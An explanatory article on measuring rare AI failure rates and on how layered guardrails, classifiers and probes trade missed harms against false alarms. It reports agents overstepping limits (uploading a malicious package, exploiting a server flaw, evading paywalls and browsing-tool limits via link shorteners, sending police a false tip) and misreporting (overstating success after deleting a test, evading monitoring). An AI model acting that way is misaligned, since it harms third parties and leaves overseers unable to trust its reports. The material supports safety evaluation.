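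OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress give an idea of how large such a group can be. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If those shares still hold among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, they come to about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

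These figures count vulnerable people and don't measure how often the model fails them. If the model responds to a suicidal user with care and directs them to a crisis line, it has followed OpenAI's policy. The estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

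Estimating failures also requires knowing how often the model responds badly in these conversations. OpenAI's published tests don't measure this. GPT-5 complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen conversations likely to go wrong. Experts also don't fully agree on what counts as a bad response. Clinicians who rated model responses on mental health agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

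A low average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 1.25 million out of 2.5 billion messages a day. At a hypothetical failure rate of one in 1,000, the model would answer 1,250 of them badly each day. Averaged over all messages, that is one failure in 2 million, which is 2,000 times lower than the rate these users face. Someone who sent 20 such messages a day for a month would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one bad answer, assuming the answers were independent.

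### How risk adds up over an agent's steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, such as opening a web page, running a command or editing a file. If each step fails with probability q, independently of the others, and one failed step is enough to make the whole task fail, a task with k steps fails with probability:

P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
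|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 would be tolerable for many single answers, but at that rate per step, most 1,000-step tasks would fail. For 99% of those tasks to succeed, the failure rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

The result is the failure rate for one task, so it can serve as p in the formula for many requests. A service that runs 10 million tasks a day, with 100 steps each, runs a billion steps a day. Even with a failure rate of one in a billion per step, it would average one failure a day.

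*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured failures in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted a test it couldn't convert. If a session had 100 equally risky and independent steps, a 2% failure rate per session would mean about one failure in every 5,000 steps, so someone checking steps at random would rarely find one.

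Real steps are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of failure. An agent that notices a mistake can sometimes undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file, and the task may still succeed. But a mistake also stays in the agent's context, where it can mislead the agent at every later step.

This seems to have happened in one incident that Anthropic investigated. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's individual actions to separate copies of it, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been during the incident. Testing the steps one at a time would probably have made the model look safer than it was.

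Chance can also hide how dangerous a situation is. In another of the incidents, a research model stopped its attack when it realised the internet connection was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. So a behaviour that appeared in only a handful of 481 million transcripts was common once the model was in the wrong situation.

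Less serious failures also occur in more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

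IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Still, a model can send a false tip in one step of a long task, and police may spend hours following it up.

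## Estimating failure rates too low to see in testing

The usual way to measure a failure rate is to run a model many times and count the failures. This stops working when failures are so rare that a test of practical size contains none. Researchers have found methods for estimating these lower rates, but the methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

### What a clean test proves

The chance that a model with failure rate p passes all of n independent tests is about e^(−np). When np is 3, that chance is about 5%, so if the true rate were 3/n or higher, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a failure. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

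| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 2.5 billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,500 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 2.5 |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. If 100 patients had no complications, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more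 common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate and the true rate may be far lower.

The largest AI companies could run three billion tests. At 500 tokens per answer, the tests would produce 1.5 trillion tokens, about as many as Google's model APIs process in 47 minutes. But the developer would also need a way to judge three billion answers, and would have to repeat both steps for each new version of the model. The bound holds only if the test requests are a random sample of what users will send.

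### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical systems in civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and it is difficult to show that a system meets this target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the target reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

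In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which calculated how long a test would take. They assumed a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

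Fixing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement forward doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Each further improvement in reliability takes longer because the faults that show up often tend to be found and fixed first. In test data from a command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

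They also asked what an observer should conclude from a period with no failures at all. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it this probability of running for a further time t:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%. The same formula works with requests in place of hours. A model that has passed a million tests has a 50% chance of handling the next million requests without a failure, but only a 0.04% chance of handling the next 2.5 billion without one.

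An observer who already had good reason to trust the system can justify better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 1,000 hours of testing can support a typical time to failure of a million hours only if the observer already believed roughly that figure. A repair also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it may have introduced a new fault.

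Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take about 1.3 years. Developers of language models have a similar advantage, since they can run thousands of copies in parallel without waiting for users to send requests. Judging the outputs may then be the slowest part of testing. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

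Another advantage language models have over flight software is that a test can reveal more than whether the model passed. Even when a model refuses a request, its token probabilities contain information about how likely it was to comply.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the test. An elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to a given request shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Suppose two models each pass a test of 1,000 requests. If the highest elicitation probability among those requests is 1% for one model and one in a billion for the other, the first is much more likely to fail after release.

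A larger set of requests will usually contain a riskier one. To predict how much riskier, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

Probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% have scores of −1.93, −1.53, −0.83 and 0.37. The score can be any number and always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating it never produces an impossible forecast, such as 140%.

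The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of requests above a given score falls exponentially at the top end. If S is that share, its logarithm then follows a straight line:

log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer requests have high scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. They then extend the line to find Q(n), the score that only one request in n exceeds. For that score S is 1/n, so −log n = a × Q(n) + b, which gives:

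Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints log n − b here, which is a sign error. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.01. Going from one request in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −log p by 2/3, from 6.91 to 4.61. A straight line means every further tenfold increase in the number of requests also multiplies −log p by 2/3.

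| Number of requests | −log p | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 26% |

The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. With the paper's sign error, the same figures would give 99% for 100,000 requests instead of 13%.

A developer can also use the line to estimate how many requests would fail routinely. In this example, about one request in 47 million has an elicitation probability of at least 50%. A service that receives 2.5 billion similar requests a day would get about 53 requests that fail at least half the time.

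Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

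The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and some by far more. These errors are less serious than they sound because many of the true probabilities were minuscule. Forecasting 10⁻³⁰ when the truth is 10⁻²⁵ is an error of a factor of 100,000, but both probabilities are too low to worry a developer.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence containing the harmful information, or of a keyword within it. Both can be calculated from the model without generating many answers. But the model could give the same information in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the real risk. In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku generated 100 to 500 answers per request, and the researchers counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability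 would exceed 50%.

The method also worked for unwanted actions by a model given an ordinary job. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet roles such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The model's answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

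For a service as a whole, the more useful figure is the chance that at least one request produces the behaviour. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, this is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

Forecasts of this chance made from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average for deployments of up to 500,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They suggest that billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation, since the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 test requests to one day of ChatGPT traffic means extending a line fitted to ten points by more than six orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope would grow, and the true curve might bend.

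### When forecasts run too high or too low

Each of n requests has a 1 in n chance of exceeding the forecast Q(n), so on average one does, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Even a perfectly fitted line would therefore be too low more than half the time, but the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were usually too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum traced this to how the method fits its line. When it fits the line to ten points, the average forecast is too high for almost any ratio of deployment size to test size that a developer would choose, including ratios as large as 10,000. This holds for any model.

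Dividing by the slope is probably part of the reason the forecast tends to be too high. Suppose the correct slope is −1, but chance variation in the ten points makes the fitted slope equally likely to be −0.5 or −1.5. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the correct rise in the score is 4.6. The two fitted lines give rises of 9.2 and 3.1, and their average of about 6.1 is too high because the shallow line overshoots by more than the steep line undershoots.

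The forecast's error also depends on the shape of the curve. The forecast runs even higher if high scores thin out faster than the straight line assumes, while slower thinning cancels part of the error. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures of risk in a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shapes varied greatly, both between measures and between sample sizes, so no single correction would suit them all.

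Underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it, which can delay a release or waste money on safeguards. The analysis shows that underestimation can happen when the test set contains none of a rare, dangerous kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 is of this kind and makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores all come from safer requests. A deployment of 100,000 requests will contain about 20 of the dangerous ones. The line might forecast a worst case of 13% when the real figure is 90%, and nothing in the test data would reveal the mistake.

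A larger test set helps. Adding unusual requests also helps, but the developer has to think of them first. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a pool of requests into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. At first this often made models more predictable by making them fail more, so they blocked any part of the training that would raise the risk of failure on a request.

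In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a small share of the prompts were optimised to extract it. The training made forecasts of the failure rate considerably more accurate without harming the model's other abilities. Since the training pools included such prompts, the experiment does not show that the method would help with unanticipated kinds of failure.

Angell and colleagues tried a forecast that does not assume a straight line. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a much easier task, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. The split was also random, so different wordings of the same query could appear in both sets. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the forecast would handle a rare kind of request that is missing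 from the sample.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

All of these forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test request, and measuring a small one directly takes many samples. Estimating it to within about 10% requires roughly 100 failures, so a request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would need about a million samples.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a less safe copy of the model and correcting for the difference. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so once in five. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the copy would contain about 100. If each of those 100 answers is 2,000 times less probable under the original, each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. They add up to 0.05 failures in 500 samples,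 or 1 in 10,000, which is the original's true rate.

In general, for k answers x₁ to xₖ sampled from the copy, the estimate is:

estimated probability = (1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy would. Both are easy to calculate from the token probabilities. h(x) is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, considers the answer harmful, and 0 if not. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

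Angell and colleagues make the copy by activation steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals while it runs. They get these numbers by comparing the average signals for safe and unsafe examples. Adding a larger multiple of the numbers makes the copy less safe. They can also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or use the copy for only the first part of an answer.

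Making the copy as harmful as possible would make the estimates unreliable. A copy that almost always gives one type of harmful answer may hardly ever give another type that the original sometimes produces. Most samples will then miss the second type and the estimate will be too low, but occasionally a sample will include such an answer with an enormous weight, which makes the estimate far too high. The researchers therefore used a tenth of their queries to choose settings that kept the estimates stable.

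The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often answers to leading but harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts, and it saved the most samples where those faults were rarest.

The researchers compared reworded queries using these estimates, which take less computation. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one insulting query was 5 in a trillion. The riskiest rewording of that query, which asked for "ways to belittle someone" on the same grounds, raised the estimate to 0.15%, or 300 million times higher. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14%.

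The lowest of these figures deserve little trust. An estimate of zero means no sampled answer was harmful, but the true probability is almost certainly above zero. The comparison runs used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, far too few to check a figure of 5 in a trillion. The higher figures are more reliable, since ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers at about the predicted rates.

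The method also needs access to the model's weights. A developer has them, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Several groups went further in 2026, mostly with small models, whose rare outputs are easier to check. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique that physicists developed to study unlikely events in molecules. It estimates how often a model with 8 million weights, trained to write children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. The software cuts a story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text. Reweighting the results to correct for that rule gives the probability of such text under the original model.

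A search that makes small changes to one story may never reach a very different kind of rare output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found that this method produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build and tune the copy, which may be very hard to get when the failure is extremely rare.

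One method is a form of importance sampling that draws samples from a copy of the model with slightly different parameters. The copy is trained to produce the rare event more often, using a signal that also rewards outputs for coming close. This training requires no examples of the event itself. The sample weights are monitored during training, and the copy is held closer to the original model when a few samples start to dominate.

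Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as a particular token appearing in the output. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

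The estimates were still imprecise. On the smaller model, each used only 128 samples once training was complete. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not to confirm that a change has halved the rate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the modified copy. It starts many answers with the original model, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely each seems to end in a failure, judging partly from the model's internal signals. It then copies some answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some in the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight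 stays the same.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and only two look suspicious. The software replaces all 100 with 50 copies drawn from the suspicious pair and 50 drawn from the other 98. The 50 suspicious copies split the pair's total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end in a harmful answer and none of the other copies do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

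Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise. Every answer comes from the original model, so a developer who changes the policy can judge the saved answers again under the new rules and get another unbiased estimate. A copy of the model designed to produce one kind of harmful answer may rarely produce the kind that a new rule forbids.

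These methods hold the request fixed and estimate how often chance leads to a bad answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the input varies at random and the model always picks its top token. It estimates how often a particular token is the top one, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

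Searching for inputs that trigger such a token often finds none, so the estimated probability is zero. Parulekar and Liu instead search the model's internal signals and divide the rare event into a series of less rare steps. If the chance of reaching each of nine levels from the one before is 1 in 10, the chance of reaching the last is 1 in a billion. The software can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of samples. The accuracy of the result depends on how well a simplified statistical description of the internal signals matches the real ones.

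In tests on models with one, two and four layers, the best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted roughly the same, the newer method did better in two of the three models and about equally well in the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe might therefore prefer the older method, while one deciding which of many small faults to fix first would probably want the less biased one.

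This precision is most useful when the developer also knows which requests are risky. The failure rate for a whole service is the average of the elicitation probabilities of all its requests. Suppose that out of a million requests, one has an elicitation probability of 10% and each of the others has a probability of one in a billion. The average is about 1 in 10 million, and the risky request accounts for 99% of it. Measuring the others more precisely would hardly change the estimate.

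### Changing users, determined attackers and fallible judges

A forecast applies to the mix of requests in the test set, and users may start sending a different mix. Suppose one kind of request has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but makes up only one in a million requests. It adds one failure per billion requests. If a popular post makes it 100 times as common, it adds one per 10 million, even though the model has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same software could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in a different one.

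Jones and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they suggest building the test set from past requests or a small public trial, and updating the forecasts as new requests arrive. That would help with gradual change, but it would help less when a developer first gives its chatbot access to users' email, since earlier conversations contain few examples of what people will then ask it to do.

Attackers are harder to allow for because the forecasts treat n requests as n random draws. An attacker chooses requests deliberately and can learn from each refusal, improve the wording and resend whatever looks promising. A request with an elicitation probability of 1%, sent 300 times, has a 95% chance of producing the harmful answer at least once. An attacker may also find a technique that did not exist when the developer built the test set. The risk from 100 skilled attempts could therefore be far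 higher than the forecast for 100,000 random ones.

The automated judge is a source of error in every method that uses one. In a plain test of 3 billion answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms. People could check all the flagged answers by hand, but if the true failure rate were one in a billion, only about three of them would be real failures.

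False alarms can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example, with 500 answers from a less safe copy, a harmful answer has a weight of 1/2,000. Safe answers are more common in the original than in the copy, so each has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly labels one safe answer harmful, the error adds 0.25% to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability of 0.01%.

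People can find false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but finding misses would mean reading the far larger number that the judge passed. If the judge does not recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, taking more samples won't help, because the judge will count every example as safe. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that the judge fails to detect. The estimated failure rate could then be close to zero however often the model caused harm.

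## How guardrail layers work and what false alarms cost

Testing can't find every failure before release, so developers also rely on guardrails that work while the service is running. A request to a large chatbot may pass through as many as nine kinds of guardrail. Each catches some harmful cases and interferes with some harmless ones. Because nearly all requests are harmless, false alarms can easily outnumber the harmful cases caught.

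### The layers a request meets

| Layer | What it works from | Main cost | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole context | Training, and some needless refusals | Large, since the model samples its reply |
| Standing instructions | The whole context | Extra tokens in every request | Large, for the same reason |
| Input check | The user's message | Running a smaller model | Small, unless the check samples its own reasoning |
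| Activation probe | The model's internal signals | Almost nothing | Indirect, through the sampled reply |
| Output check | The reply so far, sometimes with the request | Running a smaller model during the reply | Indirect, through the sampled reply |
| Rerouting | The result of another check | A weaker answer | Same as the check that triggers it |
| Tool limits | The action the model proposes | Blocked or delayed tasks | None, if the rule is fixed |
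| Account review | Many requests from one user | Staff time and loss of privacy | Depends on the flags it counts |
| Human review | A flagged case and its context | Minutes of paid work per case | Reviewers disagree with one another |

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless, but a strict guardrail might flag it because it concerns a toxin and its effects on the body.

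In refusal training, the developer trains the model before release to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes a refusal by far the most probable reply to a harmful request. This adds no computation once the model is in use, but it can make the model refuse the student too. Better training can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

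A model's trained refusals can also weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer biological safeguards switched off rarely refused the requests in one test, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so on this test the outer layers compensated for the model's weak refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks decline.

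Standing instructions can tell the model to explain medicines but not to help anyone make poisons. A developer can change these instructions far more quickly than it can retrain the model. At 2.5 billion requests a day, instructions of 2,000 tokens would add up to 5 trillion tokens daily, although servers can avoid much of that work by storing and reusing the calculation. The instructions only change how likely each reply is, so the model will sometimes fail to follow them.

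An input check examines the student's message before the model replies. It is often a smaller language model trained as a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The classifier scores the message, and the system blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The same text gets the same score apart from rounding errors, so resending a blocked message unchanged rarely helps.

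Some checks involve no chance, such as the blocklists and hash-matching that OpenAI lists among its guardrails. A blocklist contains forbidden terms, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, so neither can detect something entirely new.

Other checks reason in words before giving a verdict. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But it can be slow and use a lot of computation, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. If a check samples its reasoning, it may also give a different verdict when run again on the same input. In Larsen's tests, a language model sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

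While the model produces its reply, a probe can examine its activations, the numbers it calculates internally for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The probe adds very little computation because the model already calculates the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate checking model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

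A single odd token can score high by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side of zero.

An output check examines the reply as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply, but the user has already seen the beginning. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

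OpenAI's image generator avoids the problem of partial replies because its output check can examine the finished picture before the user sees it. A system that generates text can pause partway through a reply. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 stops sending text when a classifier on its activations is triggered, and a separate check determines whether it resumes.

If a check flags the captopril question, the system can send it to another model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. The student would probably get much the same answer from either model, while someone planning a weapon would get less help.

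Tool limits apply when the model tries to act. Software outside the model might let an agent read a calendar but require the user's approval before it sends an email. Such a fixed rule gives the same result every time, whatever the model writes. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also confines models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. But a rule covers only the actions its author thought of. Claude, for example, has used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-browsing tool.

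Account review looks for patterns across a user's requests. OpenAI recommends that companies building on its models attach a stable safety identifier to each of their users. OpenAI can then send warning and deactivation notices about an individual identifier, which allows action against one person without cutting off the whole company. But the identifiers are optional, so OpenAI can't always tell a company's users apart.

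Human review comes last because it is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes and has three more automated stages before a person responds. Reviewers can ask for more context and notice unfamiliar kinds of harm, but they often disagree, as clinicians did when they rated ChatGPT's mental-health answers.

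### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 99% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion messages, 100,000 are harmful. The check flags 99,000 of those and misses 1,000. It also flags about a million harmless messages, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

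Here h is the share of messages that are harmful, known as the base rate, c is the share of harmful messages that the check catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. The base rate strongly affects how many flags are correct. With the same check, 91% of flags would be correct if one message in 100 were harmful, but only 0.1% would be if one in a million were.

Catching more harmful messages hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if a check caught all of them, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000, a tenth of its original level.

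*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The technique had prompted US export controls. Because the figure covers only this known technique, it can't be used to estimate how well the classifier would block a new one or how many harmless requests it blocks.

Like the 99% figure, benchmark scores can mislead because test sets usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. On a moderation test set, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a check catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If a third of a test set is harmful and a check scores 83% on both measures, its false-alarm rate is about 8.5%. At the same settings, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct on traffic with one harmful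 message in 10,000.

People can't review 1.1 million flags. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 55,000 hours, nearly all of them spent on harmless messages. Those flags come from a billion messages, and ChatGPT received 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025.

Reviewing accounts only after several flags can reduce the number of people falsely suspected. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has only about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more flags that month. Among 1.2 billion such people, roughly 180,000 would still be falsely suspected each month. The real number could be higher because false alarms are not independent. For example, a toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day may get three flags in a single morning.

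### Blocking at once or checking again

If a system blocks a request whenever any of its checks flags it, every new check adds false alarms. The rates combine like the failure rates of an agent's steps, so five independent checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests would together block about 0.5% of them, or 5 million per billion.

The alternative is to block a message only if a second check also flags it. This greatly reduces false alarms, but a harmful message gets through if either check misses it. The table gives the results for a billion messages, 100,000 of them harmful, when each check has the 99% catch rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate used above.

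| Arrangement | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Two checks, block if either reacts | 10 | 2 million |
| Two checks, block only if both react | 1,990 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the checks make independent errors. Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, so adding a second one usually prevents fewer misses (second row) and clears fewer false alarms (third row) than the table shows.

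A cascade uses less compute than the second arrangement and misses fewer harmful messages. A lightweight first check screens every message and passes suspicious ones to a second check that needs more compute. Because the first check doesn't block anyone, the developer can make it very sensitive. Suppose it catches 99.9% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second check catches 99% of the harmful messages it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones. The cascade misses about 1,100 harmful messages and blocks 500,000 harmless ones. That is 100 more misses than with the single check but half as many false alarms, and the second check runs on only about 5% of traffic.

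### Anthropic's classifier cascade

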